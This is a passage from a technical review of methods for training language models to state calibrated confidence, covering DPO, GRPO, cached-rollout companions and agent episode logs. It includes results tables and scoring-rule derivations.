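They tested the models on held-out WildHallu subjects and on two datasets they did not train on: Bios, which covers 183 people, and PopQA, which covers people, cities, films and companies. In the test below, the trained models scored fixed paragraphs written by the untrained model. The Brier score and ECE-M, a version of ECE for graded labels, compare confidence with the sentence's rating divided by 10. Rank correlation is 1 if the sentences have the same order by confidence as by rating, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

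| Dataset | Measure | SFT | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildHallu | Brier score | 0.091 | 0.057 | 0.060 |
| | ECE-M | 0.152 | 0.025 | 0.050 |
| | Rank correlation | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Bios | Brier score | 0.166 | 0.085 | 0.090 |
| | ECE-M | 0.258 | 0.042 | 0.073 |
| | Rank correlation | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| PopQA | Brier score | 0.180 | 0.113 | 0.096 |
| | ECE-M | 0.259 | 0.062 | 0.017 |
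| | Rank correlation | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

DPO and GRPO both beat SFT on every measure, but neither consistently beats the other. When the models wrote their own paragraphs, DPO had the lower ECE-M on all three datasets and GRPO had the slightly higher rank correlation. With a second model, Gemma-2-9B, DPO had the lower Brier score and ECE-M on all the fixed paragraphs.

The advantage over SFT did not fully carry over to short answers. On TriviaQA, the SFT model had an ECE of 0.020, compared with 0.069 for DPO and 0.063 for GRPO. But its AUROC was only 0.56, compared with 0.71 and 0.69, so its confidence was about right on average but barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

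Zhang and colleagues also ranked the scores by how likely each model was to give them after a given sentence. For a false sentence about a system called MiniGPT4, 2 was the most likely score for both the GRPO and DPO models, followed by 3, 4 and 5, and 10 was the least likely of the eleven scores. For the SFT model, 0 was the most likely and 10 the second most likely. For a true sentence about King's College, Cambridge, the GRPO model's ranking ran in order from 10 down to 0. The DPO model's ranking began with 10, 9, 8 and 7 but then put 11, which is not on the scale, ahead of 6.

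They attribute GRPO's better ordering to its reward, which depends on the distance between confidence and rating. A DPO pair doesn't include this distance. If the right score is 10, a losing score of 9 counts the same as a losing score of 0. DPO probably learned its partial order because similar sentences received neighbouring ratings. These example sentences illustrate the difference but are too few to measure it.

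### The labels differed too

DPO and GRPO used ratings from different models, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of off-policy versus on-policy training. GPT-4o rated the sentences for the DPO pairs. Using it to rate fresh paragraphs throughout GRPO training was too expensive, so a frozen copy of the original Llama model rated those. GPT-4o also supplied the ratings for the tests, so DPO, unlike GRPO, was trained and tested on ratings from the same model.

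Zhang and colleagues ran an ablation that removes most of this difference. They rebuilt the DPO pairs with ratings from the Llama model itself and tested again on WildHallu, still with fixed paragraphs:

| Training | Source of ratings | Brier score | ECE-M | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | GPT-4o | 0.091 | 0.152 | 0.51 |
| SFT | Llama | 0.082 | 0.090 | 0.50 |
| DPO | GPT-4o | 0.060 | 0.050 | 0.60 |
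| DPO | Llama | 0.072 | 0.098 | 0.58 |
| GRPO | Llama | 0.057 | 0.025 | 0.57 |

They describe the self-labelled DPO model as slightly worse than the original, but its ECE-M is nearly twice as high. When GRPO and DPO use ratings from the same source, GRPO's ECE-M is about a quarter of DPO's, and DPO no longer beats SFT on that measure. When the models wrote their own paragraphs, GRPO still had the lower Brier score (0.060, against 0.071 for DPO), but the ECE-M figures were close (0.082 for GRPO and 0.078 for DPO). DPO's good results therefore depend partly on a stronger labeller.

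Even in this comparison, DPO and GRPO differ in other ways. GRPO's reward includes a small bonus for true sentences and a penalty for malformed scores, and the pairs include neither. DPO also has an advantage in the fixed-paragraph test, because the untrained model wrote both the training pairs and the test paragraphs. Because all of the recorded text came from that same model, the experiment does not show how well pairs would work with another model's answers.

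### Is the pair loss a proper scoring rule?

The pair loss is a proper scoring rule for the probability it computes from the margin, but generally not for the confidence the model reports. The following calculation is original to this report.

Take the simplest case. The model says "yes" or "no" to whether a recorded answer is correct. The winner is whichever label came true, and the loser is the other one. Among the answers that the model can't tell apart, a share p is correct. Let q be the trained model's probability of "yes" and r the reference model's. When "yes" wins, the margin is

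m = β( log[q/(1 − q)] − log[r/(1 − r)] ),

and when "no" wins, it is −m. The expected loss is therefore −p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m). This is the expected log-score penalty for reporting σ(m), so it is lowest when σ(m) = p. Solving for q gives

q/(1 − q) = r/(1 − r) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β).

At the optimum, training multiplies the reference odds by the true odds raised to the power 1/β. If p = 0.6, the true odds are 1.5. With β = 0.1 and a reference that gives "yes" and "no" equal probability, the trained odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the model outputs "yes" with 98% probability.

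| β | q if the reference says 0.5 | q if the reference says 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 0.3 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 0.05 | 0.9997 | 0.9998 |

The last column shows that a perfectly calibrated reference model becomes overconfident after training, even with β = 1. Comparing the trained model with its reference and computing σ(m) still recovers the correct probability, which is 0.6 in every row, but a user who reads the trained model's own probability sees q.

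The same reasoning applies to written scores. Let wᵢ be how often the fact-checker gives rating i to sentences that the model can't tell apart. If the losing score is drawn evenly from the other ratings, the optimal policy writes score i with a probability proportional to rᵢ wᵢ^(1/β), where rᵢ is the reference model's probability for that score. With a small β, nearly all the probability goes to the most frequent rating unless the reference model gives another rating a much higher probability, whereas the average rating would give the best expected Brier score. If every rating is 0 or 10, a score of 6 never wins a comparison, so the model would learn to write 10 rather than 6 for a claim with a 60% chance of being true.

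Graded ratings soften this effect because the most frequent rating is often close to the average. Suppose that similar sentences receive ratings of 5, 6, 7 and 8 with frequencies of 20%, 40%, 30% and 10%. The average is 6.3. With β = 0.1 and a uniform reference, the optimal policy writes 6 about 95% of the time, which is a small error. Intermediate ratings are natural for sentences that contain several facts. In Zhang and colleagues' fact-checking prompt, one example sentence has the right year for Einstein's Nobel Prize but the wrong reason, and it is rated 6. Such a rating measures how much of the sentence is true, not the chance that it is true, so 6 is the correct score even when there is no uncertainty about what is wrong with the sentence.

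Their GRPO experiments also suggest that graded ratings help. A reward that falls linearly with the error encourages extreme confidence reports when outcomes are only 0 or 1, but with graded ratings it encourages reporting the median rating. The linear reward worked moderately well, with an ECE-M of 0.108 on WildHallu, compared with 0.087 for a quadratic reward and 0.025 for the log-based one.

DPO's advantage over SFT must come from what each method learns in limited training, because both would write the same score if fully trained. The SFT model would then give each score a probability equal to its frequency in the winning outputs. Zhang and colleagues always took the most probable token at test time, so the model would write the most frequent score, as DPO's would. A plausible reason for the advantage is that the text shared by the two outputs in a pair cancels in DPO's loss.

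### Holding the claims fixed

*Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) uses preference pairs instead of an on-policy reward to separate confidence from the content of the answer. The model reasons about a question, then lists separate factual claims with a confidence for each. GRPO compares several complete outputs to the same question, and those outputs usually make different claims. Suppose one output makes two true claims at 0.9 confidence, while another makes one true claim at 0.9 and one false claim at 0.5. The average Brier reward is 0.99 for the first and 0.87 for the second. GRPO then reinforces the first output, even though the confidence scores in the second may reflect the model's uncertainty just as well.

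The first of three training stages uses SFT to teach the format and GRPO to reward claims that are relevant, checkable and faithful to the reasoning. The second stage trains confidence with DPO. For each prompt, Liu and Wang sample four outputs, take the one with the worst Brier score as the rejected answer, and check its claims against retrieved evidence. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, then rewrites the confidence scores and the reasoning behind them but leaves the claims unchanged. This rewritten version is the preferred answer. The third stage uses GRPO to make the claims more accurate, and it updates only on the words of the claims so that it does not directly train the confidence scores.

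The table gives their results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on FactBench, a set of questions that tend to elicit false claims. Both rows with a calibration reward use 16 outputs per prompt and a Brier reward reweighted to counter the excess of true claims.

| Training after the first stage | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | 0.157 | 0.200 | 0.605 |
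| GRPO for calibration only | 78.5% | 0.136 | 0.197 | 0.602 |
| GRPO for accuracy and calibration together | 83.9% | 0.143 | 0.188 | 0.621 |
| DPO on confidence pairs | 82.5% | 0.159 | 0.214 | 0.648 |
| DPO on confidence pairs, then GRPO for accuracy | 84.4% | 0.136 | 0.195 | 0.667 |

On this benchmark, DPO improved AUROC the most of any single step, but ECE stayed the same and the Brier score got worse, so the pairs taught the model to rank its claims better without improving its calibration. Liu and Wang put more weight on AUROC because a model that always reports the same confidence can have a good ECE. However, AUROC doesn't measure overconfidence.

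This is roughly what we would expect from the calculation above. Llama-3.3-70B was told to assign confidence above 0.8 to supported claims, about 0.5 to claims with inconclusive evidence, and near 0 to unsupported ones. The winning scores therefore reflect the outcome of the check rather than the model's chance of being right, and few fall in between.

The results were better on Biography, which asks for descriptions of people. The DPO stage cut ECE there from 0.438 to 0.195 and the Brier score from 0.446 to 0.266. Accuracy also rose from 49.2% to 64.7%, which could account for about 0.15 of the fall in ECE if the model had been overconfident throughout. The rise in accuracy is surprising because both outputs in a pair make the same claims. It may have happened because the system drops claims with confidence below 0.8 before it writes its final answer, so better ranking would remove more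 false claims.

The comparison with GRPO has another confound. A much larger model rewrote the reasoning about uncertainty in the winning outputs, and the 8-billion-parameter model can learn from that reasoning, whereas the GRPO arms received only a numerical reward.

### Other ways to choose the better score

Choosing the better confidence score in a pair does not require a fact-checker. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) starts from ordinary preference data, in which one response to a prompt is preferred to another. It attaches a random high score and a random low score to each response, then treats the high score as better for the preferred response and the low score as better for the other one. Its loss adds these two comparisons to the usual DPO loss between the responses themselves.

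They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model this way and compared it with a control trained with standard DPO on the same responses. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, ECE was 0.104 with the confidence pairs and 0.212 without them. On CommonsenseQA, it was 0.051 with them and 0.116 without. But on SciQ, a set of science questions, ECE was higher with the confidence pairs, at 0.097 compared with 0.015. The model answers about 89% of those questions correctly, whereas the training data has equal numbers of high-confidence and low-confidence winners. That balance may have made the model too cautious on easy questions.

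*Direct Confidence Alignment* (Zhang, Mayowa and colleagues, 2025) builds its pairs without judging the quality of the answers. The losing output is the model's original answer with its stated confidence, and the winning output replaces that number with the probability of the answer token. Training on these pairs is meant to make the two kinds of confidence agree. For Gemma-2-9B, the average gap between them fell from 9.9 to 5.0 percentage points, although the model may just have learned to report high confidence more often. The gap grew from 23 to 49 points for Mistral-7B and from 39 to 44 for Llama-3.2-3B, so using identical text in the two outputs is not enough to make the method reliable. Even where it works, the stated confidence can only be as well calibrated as the token probabilities it copies.

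*LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024), an earlier method, let the text vary. It aimed to make answers sound as confident as they should, through tone and detail as well as numbers. A Mistral-7B model wrote ten responses to each of 10,000 trivia questions. A second model, the listener, saw each response with the answer removed and decided whether to accept it. Correct responses that the listener accepted and wrong ones that it rejected ranked highest, followed by correct ones that it rejected, then wrong ones that it accepted.

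After DPO on about 14,000 such pairs, the AUROC of the listener's acceptance probabilities rose from 0.54 to 0.74 for Mistral-7B, and their ECE fell from 0.15 to 0.12. Training on the Mistral responses also helped Llama-3-70B, a larger model from another family, where AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.80 and ECE fell from 0.27 to 0.14. In a small study, five human annotators accepted 17 wrong answers from the trained Mistral model and 32 from the original. They accepted nearly the same number of correct answers from each (30 and 31).

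The winning and losing responses in these pairs can contain different answers, so training can change what the model answers as well as how confident it sounds. To separate the two effects, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also trained on pairs that preferred correct answers regardless of the listener. This raised Mistral's AUROC only to 0.58, so most of the gain came from the listener's judgements. One drawback of training with the listener was that Mistral declined to answer 25% of questions, up from 1%. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) finds that DPO on pairs of right and wrong answers with no confidence signal degrades calibration.

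### Pairs of forecasts

Forecasts directly test the calculation for binary outcomes, because an event either happens or doesn't. In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025) had two 14-billion-parameter models each write two forecasts, with reasoning, for 9,427 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The forecast closer to the outcome became the preferred answer. For example, if the event did not happen, a forecast of 4% was preferred to one of 8%. They then trained the models on these pairs using DPO with β = 0.1.

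This ranking ignores how much closer the winner was. If an event has a 60% chance, a forecast of 100% beats a forecast of 60% whenever the event happens, which is 60% of the time. The 60% forecast has the better expected Brier score, but the 100% forecast wins more comparisons. Training on enough such pairs would therefore favour extreme forecasts.

On 2,300 later questions, the average Brier score improved from 0.212 to 0.197 for DeepSeek-R1 14B and from 0.221 to 0.200 for Phi-4. Control models, trained on the same pairs with randomly chosen winners, scored 0.212 and 0.214, respectively. This also fits the calculation, since choosing winners at random corresponds to p = 0.5, which leaves the reference odds unchanged.

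The individual forecasts became more extreme. For DeepSeek-R1, the share of forecasts within about 0.22 of the outcome rose from 23% to 33%, and the share that missed by more than about 0.71 rose from 7.5% to 8.5%. Phi-4 showed the same pattern. The more extreme forecasts were more accurate on average, perhaps because the original models' forecasts had been too close to 50%. Training also stopped after four or five epochs, probably well before the optimum. Without a measure of calibration, however, these results don't show whether the stated probabilities came closer to how often the events happened.

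A follow-up study, *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), did measure calibration. It compared DPO with three on-policy methods on 10,000 Polymarket questions, again starting from DeepSeek-R1 14B. ReMax, which rewards each fresh forecast with its negative Brier score minus a learned baseline, performed best. It reached a Brier score of 0.199 and an ECE of 0.067, compared with 0.215 and 0.089 for the untrained model, and it beat DPO on both.

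ReMax and DPO differed in more than the age of their data. ReMax used the size of each error, while DPO used only preferences between outputs. DPO also made four passes through the data at five times ReMax's learning rate, while ReMax made a single pass in chronological order. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues avoided repeated passes for the on-policy methods because they found that such passes caused severe overfitting, so DPO's extra passes may have put it at a disadvantage.

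## Learning from recorded episodes and cached rollouts

Each record in a log of past episodes or answers includes an outcome that developers can use to score any reported confidence, so no one has to choose the better of two confidence scores, as they would for preference pairs. An agent's log shows what the agent saw and did at each step and whether it succeeded. Training a model on checkable questions also produces thousands of answers with correctness labels, which developers can save.

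### One outcome for a whole episode

An episode has many steps but only one outcome, so the simplest method labels every step with that outcome. Suppose an agent is asked to clean a mug and put it on a desk, and succeeds in twelve steps. The log yields twelve prefixes, each containing the task and everything up to that point, and each gets the label 1. If the agent fails, every prefix gets 0, including early ones where nothing had gone wrong yet.

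These labels are crude for any single step but correct on average. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) scores the report at every prefix against the final outcome with a strictly proper rule. It proves that the expected total is highest only if each report equals the chance of success from that prefix. This chance is the share of continuations that would succeed if the same policy continued from that point many times. It should fall after a mistake and rise after a recovery.

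In off-policy training, it matters which policy produced the recorded episodes. Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, prove for robots that the predictor with the lowest expected Brier score is the value function of that policy, which here means its chance of success. If the recorded agent succeeds 30% of the time once it has the mug at the sink, a model that learns perfectly from the log will report 0.3, even if the current model would succeed 60% of the time. The correctness label on a recorded trivia answer stays valid when the policy changes.

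The final outcome, a single 0 or 1, is also a noisy target for an early step's prediction. Temporal-difference learning instead moves each step's prediction towards the next step's prediction, and only the last one towards the outcome. If the prediction is 0.4 at step 5 and 0.7 at step 6, the target for step 5 is 0.7. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues tested this on predictors whose only input was a robot policy's action probabilities. On unseen tasks for a WidowX robot arm, temporal-difference learning gave a Brier score of 0.192, compared with 0.344 when the final outcome was the target for every step. The gains were less consistent for predictors that used the policy's internal activations. The predictors trained on final outcomes also used a different loss (cross-entropy), so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the target.

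Some monitors, such as *PrefixGuard* (2026), can mark a prefix as positive only if the run fails within a chosen number of further steps. Earlier prefixes of the same failed run then count as negative, even if they already contain evidence of the failure. These labels suit a warning system, but a model trained on them would learn the chance of failing soon rather than the chance of failing at all.

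### Training an agent on its old games

Hathidara labels every step with the episode's final outcome. The agent, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, works in three text environments: ALFWorld (household chores), TextWorld (adventure games) and WebShop (a simulated online shop). The untrained agent played each game once. The training data, balanced between successes and failures, contained 1,068 prefixes from 200 ALFWorld games, 943 from 200 TextWorld games and 1,066 from 372 WebShop games.

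For each prefix, the current model generates eight outputs, each with an action and a confidence that the episode will succeed. The reward has three parts:

- 0.5 if the action matches the recorded one
- 0.2 if the confidence is in the right format
- 0.3 times the Brier reward for the confidence, scored against the recorded outcome

Only the prefix and the outcome are off-policy here, so the outcome may be the wrong label if the model's new action differs from the recorded one. Rewarding the model for copying the recorded action reduces this mismatch, but it also rewards copying in failed episodes, which teaches the model to act like the untrained agent rather than to succeed.

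Balancing also raised the success rate in the WebShop data from 7% to 35%, so a model that fits the balanced data will be overconfident on ordinary WebShop games, an error that AUROC doesn't measure.

All eight outputs for a prefix share one outcome, so the calibration reward is greatest for the highest of the eight confidences if the recorded episode succeeded, and for the lowest if it failed. The model can learn an intermediate probability only by averaging over many similar prefixes, and GRPO can distort that average because it usually divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose 70% of a set of similar prefixes led to success, and the model reports 0.6 on half of its outputs and 0.8 on the other half. After a success, the Brier rewards are 0.84 and 0.96, so the higher report is 0.06 above the group mean. After a failure, they are 0.64 and 0.36, so it is 0.14 below.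 The average push on the higher report is 0.7 × 0.06 − 0.3 × 0.14 = 0, which is correct because 0.6 and 0.8 are equally far from the true probability of 0.7. Dividing by the standard deviation turns +0.06 into +1 and −0.14 into −1. The average push is then 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 towards the higher report, and the model drifts towards certainty. In Hathidara's setup, the action and format rewards also add to the standard deviation, so any such effect would be weaker.

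### What the offline gains contain

On held-out recordings, training raised the AUROC of step confidence as a predictor of episode outcome in all three environments. The table also includes two other predictors of success: a regression on only the step number and the length of the model's output, and the untrained model's token entropy. Token entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and lower entropy counts as higher confidence.

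| AUROC | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, untrained | 0.517 | 0.578 | 0.462 |
| Stated confidence, trained | 0.681 | 0.722 | 0.850 |
| Step number and output length only | 0.787 | 0.855 | 0.799 |
| Trained confidence with those two removed | 0.626 | 0.677 | 0.811 |
| Token entropy, untrained | 0.741 | 0.667 | 0.806 |

After training, the success rate among the 10% of steps with the highest confidence was about 4.3 times the average in each environment, up from 1.1 to 1.6 times before training.

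Some of the improvement came from learning the format. Hathidara scores a missing confidence as 0.5, and the untrained model often left it out. On the steps where it did state a confidence, its AUROC was 0.610 in ALFWorld and 0.619 in TextWorld. Using these scores as the baseline roughly halves the gain in ALFWorld and cuts it by about a quarter in TextWorld. The WebShop gain is the largest but also the least certain, because only about 20 of the test steps there came from successful episodes.

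The main caution is that, in ALFWorld and TextWorld, step number and output length predict success better than the trained confidence does. Failed episodes tend to run longer, so most late steps belong to failures. In Hathidara's live ALFWorld tests, the untrained agent solved 20% of episodes, but those episodes contained only 5.7% of all steps. We would expect this share if successes took about 7 steps and failures ran to the 30-step limit. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) similarly points out that calibration at a late step is measured only on the runs that last that long, which are not a typical sample.

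An agent can reasonably become less confident as it runs out of steps, but a step counter could supply that information without any training. Training did add information beyond this, because after Hathidara removed what step number and output length explain, the trained confidence still had an AUROC of 0.626 to 0.811, while the untrained confidence was near chance. In ALFWorld, however, the untrained model's token entropy predicted better than the trained confidence, both before this correction and after it, when their AUROCs were 0.707 and 0.626. Training also removed much of the signal in token entropy. In WebShop, the trained model's entropy had an AUROC of only 0.430.

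These recordings don't control for task difficulty, because each game was recorded only once. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter. In one example, an agent attempts two coding tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that assigns each task its failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs, although it can't tell a good attempt at either task from a bad one. On 80,036 coding runs, a similar predictor, which used the outcomes of the same model's other attempts at the task, had an overall AUROC of 0.945. Its AUROC within a task was 0.5 by construction.

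### Reward form and advantage estimator

Hathidara also compared six calibration rewards on WebShop. The Brier reward gave an AUROC of 0.864, and the others ranged from 0.820 to 0.882, with overlapping confidence intervals. Training without a calibration reward gave 0.559. Even a linear reward, which is not a proper scoring rule, reached 0.839.

The choice of scoring rule can still matter for calibration. When eight outputs share one outcome, all six rewards rank them in the same order, since higher confidence always earns more after a success and less after a failure. The rewards differ in how much more or less, which affects whether a report of 0.7 comes true 70% of the time but may have little effect on AUROC. In separate runs with a reward based only on ranking, reports of 0.8 or higher averaged 0.86, but only a third of them came from successful episodes.

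The advantage estimator, which turns rewards into updates, made a larger difference. Hathidara compared GRPO, which subtracts the mean reward of all eight outputs, with RLOO, which subtracts the mean of the other seven, and with PPO, which uses a learned critic. All three used the ranking reward plus a small bonus for reports near 0.5.

| Estimator | AUROC, seed 0 | AUROC, seed 1 |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 0.801 | 0.876 |
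| GRPO | 0.613 | 0.676 |
| PPO | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The different baseline can't explain RLOO's lead over GRPO. For a group of eight, subtracting the mean of the other seven gives exactly 8/7 times the result of subtracting the mean of all eight, so RLOO's updates point in the same direction and are only 14% larger. A more likely cause is that GRPO normally divides by the standard deviation and RLOO doesn't. With two seeds per method, chance could also have contributed. PPO failed because its critic started untrained and gave noisy estimates, and the model ended up reporting the same confidence every time.

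### The same agent trained on live episodes

In the online arm, the agent learns from its own new attempts. In each of 120 iterations, it attempts four ALFWorld tasks six times each. A step's update depends on whether its attempt succeeded and on how well its confidence matched the outcome, both measured relative to the group of six attempts at the same task. A group can contain both successes and failures.

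The untrained agent's AUROC over the first three steps of each episode was 0.689. Four versions of the calibration reward raised it by 0.048 to 0.101, while a control trained only on task success and format gained 0.019. These gains are smaller than the offline ones, but the two experiments differ in almost every respect. The table compares the offline ALFWorld run with the online run that used the Brier reward and the bonus for reports near 0.5.

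| | Offline | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Training episodes | 200 recordings of the untrained agent | 2,880 new attempts |
| Weight of the Brier reward | 0.3 | 1 |
| Reward for acting | copying the recorded action | completing the task |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Test episodes | recordings of the untrained agent | each agent's own attempts |
| AUROC over all steps, untrained | 0.517 | 0.740 |
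| AUROC over all steps, trained | 0.681 | 0.799 |

The same untrained model appears in both columns, but its AUROC differs by 0.22 between them, which is more than either kind of training added. One reason is that the model stated its confidence in 98% of steps in the live tests, while in the offline test many reports were missing and were replaced with 0.5. Offline training therefore had more room to improve, so neither its larger gain nor the online agent's higher final AUROC shows which kind of training works better.

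Calibration improved online, with ECE over all steps falling from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115. But Hathidara notes that much of this improvement came from learning how rarely a step belongs to a successful episode. Always reporting 0.057 would give a Brier score of 0.054, compared with 0.044 to 0.054 for the four trained agents.

The bonus for reports near 0.5 probably accounts for most of the remaining error in the two runs that used it. Adding that bonus to the Brier reward shifts the best report from the true probability p to (p + 0.2)/1.4. At the average success rate of 0.057, the best report is 0.18, and the agent in the table reported 0.16 on average, with an ECE of 0.115. Two other runs instead gave a bonus for differing from the group's average confidence, and their ECE was about 0.05.

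Repeated attempts also let Hathidara compare successes and failures on the same task. In the first three steps, within-task AUROC was 0.606 before training and 0.585 to 0.661 after it, with no clear gain in any run. The agent had instead become better at recognizing which tasks it would fail, and recognized them sooner. At the first step, before any feedback from the environment, its AUROC across all tasks rose from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700. In TextWorld, within-task AUROC improved in the first three steps, but Hathidara could not separate the effect of the calibration reward from that of stating confidence more often.

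Studies of other agents also find it hard to predict early whether a particular attempt will fail. In the 80,036 coding runs, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found a within-task AUROC of 0.52 after two turns and 0.65 after twenty. They estimate that stopping bad runs early saves resources only when this AUROC reaches about 0.84 to 0.93. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports that uncertainty midway through a research task is a poor predictor of the final result, partly because agents switch lines of search. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) reports better early prediction. Its classifier, which uses the internal activations of a small WebShop agent, reached an AUROC of 0.896 by the third round. Comparing episodes at the same round removes the effect of depth, but an AUROC pooled over tasks can still reflect differences in task difficulty.

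### CoCal: a companion trained on cached rollouts

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, reuse the answers a model produces during ordinary RLVR in a method they call Companion Confidence Calibration (CoCal). They trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with GRPO for 120 steps. At each step, the model answered 256 questions eight times each and a checker marked the answers, giving 245,760 labelled responses over the run. They saved the final-layer hidden states (internal activations) for each response, then trained a small separate network, the companion, to predict from these states whether the response was correct.

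The companion is a supervised classifier trained with a Brier loss, the squared error between its prediction and the correctness label. Only the model that answers the questions is trained with reinforcement learning.

Ni and colleagues train the companion after the run but replay the saved responses in the order the model produced them. The companion for step 80 is trained only on responses from steps 1 to 80. Each pass through the data starts with answers from the weakest version of the model and ends with those from the most recent. This imitates training the companion alongside the model without complicating the original run.

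Because the companion has separate parameters, its updates never reach the main model, whose answers and accuracy are exactly those of ordinary RLVR. The main model also can't improve the calibration reward by choosing answers that are easy to judge, such as ones that are certainly wrong.

The comparison below averages results across five maths benchmarks. RLCR, from Damani and colleagues, trains answers and written confidence with one combined reward. DCPO also trains both in the same model, but rewards the reasoning and answer for correctness and the confidence for calibration. PostCal trains the same kind of companion as CoCal on new responses from the finished model.

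| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCal | 63.8% | 0.096 | 0.896 |
| RLCR | 53.9% | 0.105 | 0.857 |
| DCPO | 58.8% | 0.139 | 0.831 |
| PostCal | 63.8% | 0.120 | 0.872 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 63.8% | 0.129 | 0.904 |

CoCal's clearest advantage over joint training is in accuracy. Its ECE was only slightly better than RLCR's, and it was worse at step 80. The accuracy lost to joint training varied with the model. On the AIME 2024 competition set, RLCR scored 15 points below ordinary RLVR for the 8-billion-parameter model but only 2 points below for the 14-billion-parameter one.

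Unlike the joint methods, CoCal has separate parameters, trains by supervised learning, and reads hidden states instead of writing a number. The methods also assessed different answers, since joint training changed what the model wrote. The results show that CoCal works as a whole, but not which part of it is responsible.

The choice of label also affects calibration. In one variant, the target for a correct response is the share of correct answers to that question, and the target for a wrong response is 0. For the question about Australia's capital, every Canberra answer would get 0.7 and every Sydney answer 0. Even a companion that could tell the two apart perfectly would report only 0.7 for an answer certain to be correct, so this label leads to underconfidence. Consistent with this, the variant's mean confidence was 0.593, compared with 0.644 for the standard version and an accuracy of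 0.638.

The comparison with PostCal tests the value of old data more directly, because both companions have the same design and judge the same test answers. Ni and colleagues compared them at eight dataset sizes, with equal numbers of sampled responses, and CoCal had better ECE and AUROC at seven. CoCal's data included responses from early versions of the model, so it contained more wrong answers, which Ni and colleagues suggest helped reduce overconfidence. But the age of the data was not the only difference, because PostCal trained on shuffled data rather than in chronological order. Generating PostCal's new responses took 14 hours on one GPU, while training the companion took about 15 seconds.

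CoCal's lead over the other trained methods grew when Ni and colleagues trained them on maths and tested them on factual questions. Its AUROC there was 0.726, compared with 0.667 for PostCal and 0.666 for RLCR. Agreement among ten sampled answers had a slightly higher AUROC (0.739) but was badly overconfident (ECE 0.322). However, CoCal's companion needs access to the model's hidden states, and it does not improve the confidence that the model itself writes.

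A companion trained at one stage of the run also worked at others. When Ni and colleagues trained it on data up to step 40, 80 or 120 and tested it on the model from another of those steps, AUROC stayed between 0.869 and 0.893. The companion transferred less reliably to the later RLCR models.

In *Test-Time Confidence Adaptation under RL-Induced Trajectory Shift*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found much worse transfer for agents. They applied six confidence estimators developed on a base model to the same model after reinforcement learning on multi-step tool use. On the NQ question set, four of the six lost between 12% and 34% of their AUROC, and one that uses hidden states fell from 0.745 to 0.491, no better than chance.

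Ren and colleagues then tested three of the estimators on questions where the base model and the new model had received the same tool results and given the same answer. Replacing the new model's reasoning with the base model's recovered between 11% and 52% of the remaining loss, so the change in reasoning was part of the cause. Their estimators had been trained only on the base model, whereas CoCal's companion had also been trained on responses from the reinforcement learning run, which may be why it performed better on later versions.

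## When the recorded answers differ from the model's own

The confidence estimators that Ren and colleagues tested got worse because the model being evaluated had changed. Similarly, any confidence report trained on recorded answers can be badly calibrated on the current model's answers, even if it is perfectly calibrated on the behaviour policy's.

### A calibrated report that turns out wrong

Suppose a file contains two types of solution to maths problems. Type A works through every step and is right 90% of the time. Type B takes a shortcut and is right 40% of the time. The behaviour policy generated 80% type A and 20% type B, so the accuracy in the file is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80. If the model can't tell the types apart when it reports its confidence, it maximises the Brier reward by always reporting 0.80.

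However, the current model writes 20% type A and 80% type B answers. Its accuracy is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.50, so a reported confidence of 0.80 is 30 percentage points too high, even though every label in the file is correct.

Importance weights correct this. Each recorded type A solution gets a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and each type B solution gets 0.8/0.2 = 4. The weighted accuracy is 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 4 × 0.4 = 0.50, so a model trained with these weights learns to report 0.50.

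If a model can distinguish A from B, training doesn't require importance weights. The model learns to report 0.9 for one type and 0.4 for the other, and both numbers are correct whatever the proportions of A and B.

| Report | ECE on the file | Brier score on the file | ECE on the model's own answers | Brier score on the model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 on everything | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
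| 0.50 on everything (weighted training) | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 on A, 0.40 on B | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.21 |

Covariate shift is a change in the mix of inputs that leaves the probability of each outcome, given the input, unchanged. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) gives the standard result, which it credits to Shimodaira. With enough data, a correctly specified model (one that can represent the true probabilities) learns the best predictions without importance weights. A model too constrained to represent those probabilities benefits from weights. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) adds that large, flexible models can be misspecified too, so a language model's size alone doesn't determine whether it needs weights.

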